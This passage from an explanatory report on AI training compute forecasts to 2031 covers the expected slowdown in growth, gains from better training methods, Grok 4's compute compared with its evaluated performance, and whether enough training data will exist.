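The model for 2031 would train around the end of 2030 and almost exactly match the worked example. The match is weak confirmation, because in both calculations the run uses about a quarter of its developer's chips, and Nesov's capacity figures after 2027 follow SemiAnalysis's forecast. The timing of the slowdown is more useful. Training computation grows about 3.9 times a year from 2026 to 2028 but only 2.2 times a year from 2028 to 2031, when developers' capacity can no longer grow much faster than the world's.

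Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* was more optimistic. It judged that existing trends could feasibly continue until 2030, and listed chip or energy shortages, nervous investors and strict regulation among the most credible reasons they might not.

### Why slower growth need not stop progress

Josh You expects no sudden "wall" in 2029 even if the leading developers' growth slows. Total computing keeps rising even when spending is flat. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing performance and bought 60 of them in the past year. If spending stays the same and each dollar buys 30% more performance every year, the world adds 78, 101 and 132 units over the next three years. Ignoring retired chips, the total reaches 411 units, more than four times where it started. At the recent growth rate of 2.5 times a year, it would rise almost 16-fold over the same period.

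Better training methods also reduce the computation needed for a given result. EPRI cites an estimate that the computation needed has fallen by a factor of about three every year over the past decade. If that continued while the growth in training computation slowed from 5 times a year to 2.5, the combined gain from better methods and more computation would fall from 15 times a year to 7.5. The slowdown could be larger because researchers need computing for the experiments that lead to better methods, although a company can keep running experiments on the chips it already has.

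Grok 4 is evidence that size alone doesn't decide how good a model is. It was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer. If the speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is right, Anthropic trained it with less than a third of the computation used for Grok 4.

A shortage of text could make very large runs less worthwhile. Training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters the model uses per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. Nesov estimates that a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 would ideally use 3.7 trillion such parameters and 900 trillion tokens, but assumes that developers have only 200 trillion different tokens. They could instead train a model about twice as large and use each token about twice. This would take the same computation, but the model would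 learn less. By 2031 the ideal amount of data would be 15 times what is available, and each token would be used about four times.

The shortage may be milder than that. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, counting images, video and repeated use of the same text. Near the top of that range, even Nesov's 2031 model would have enough data.
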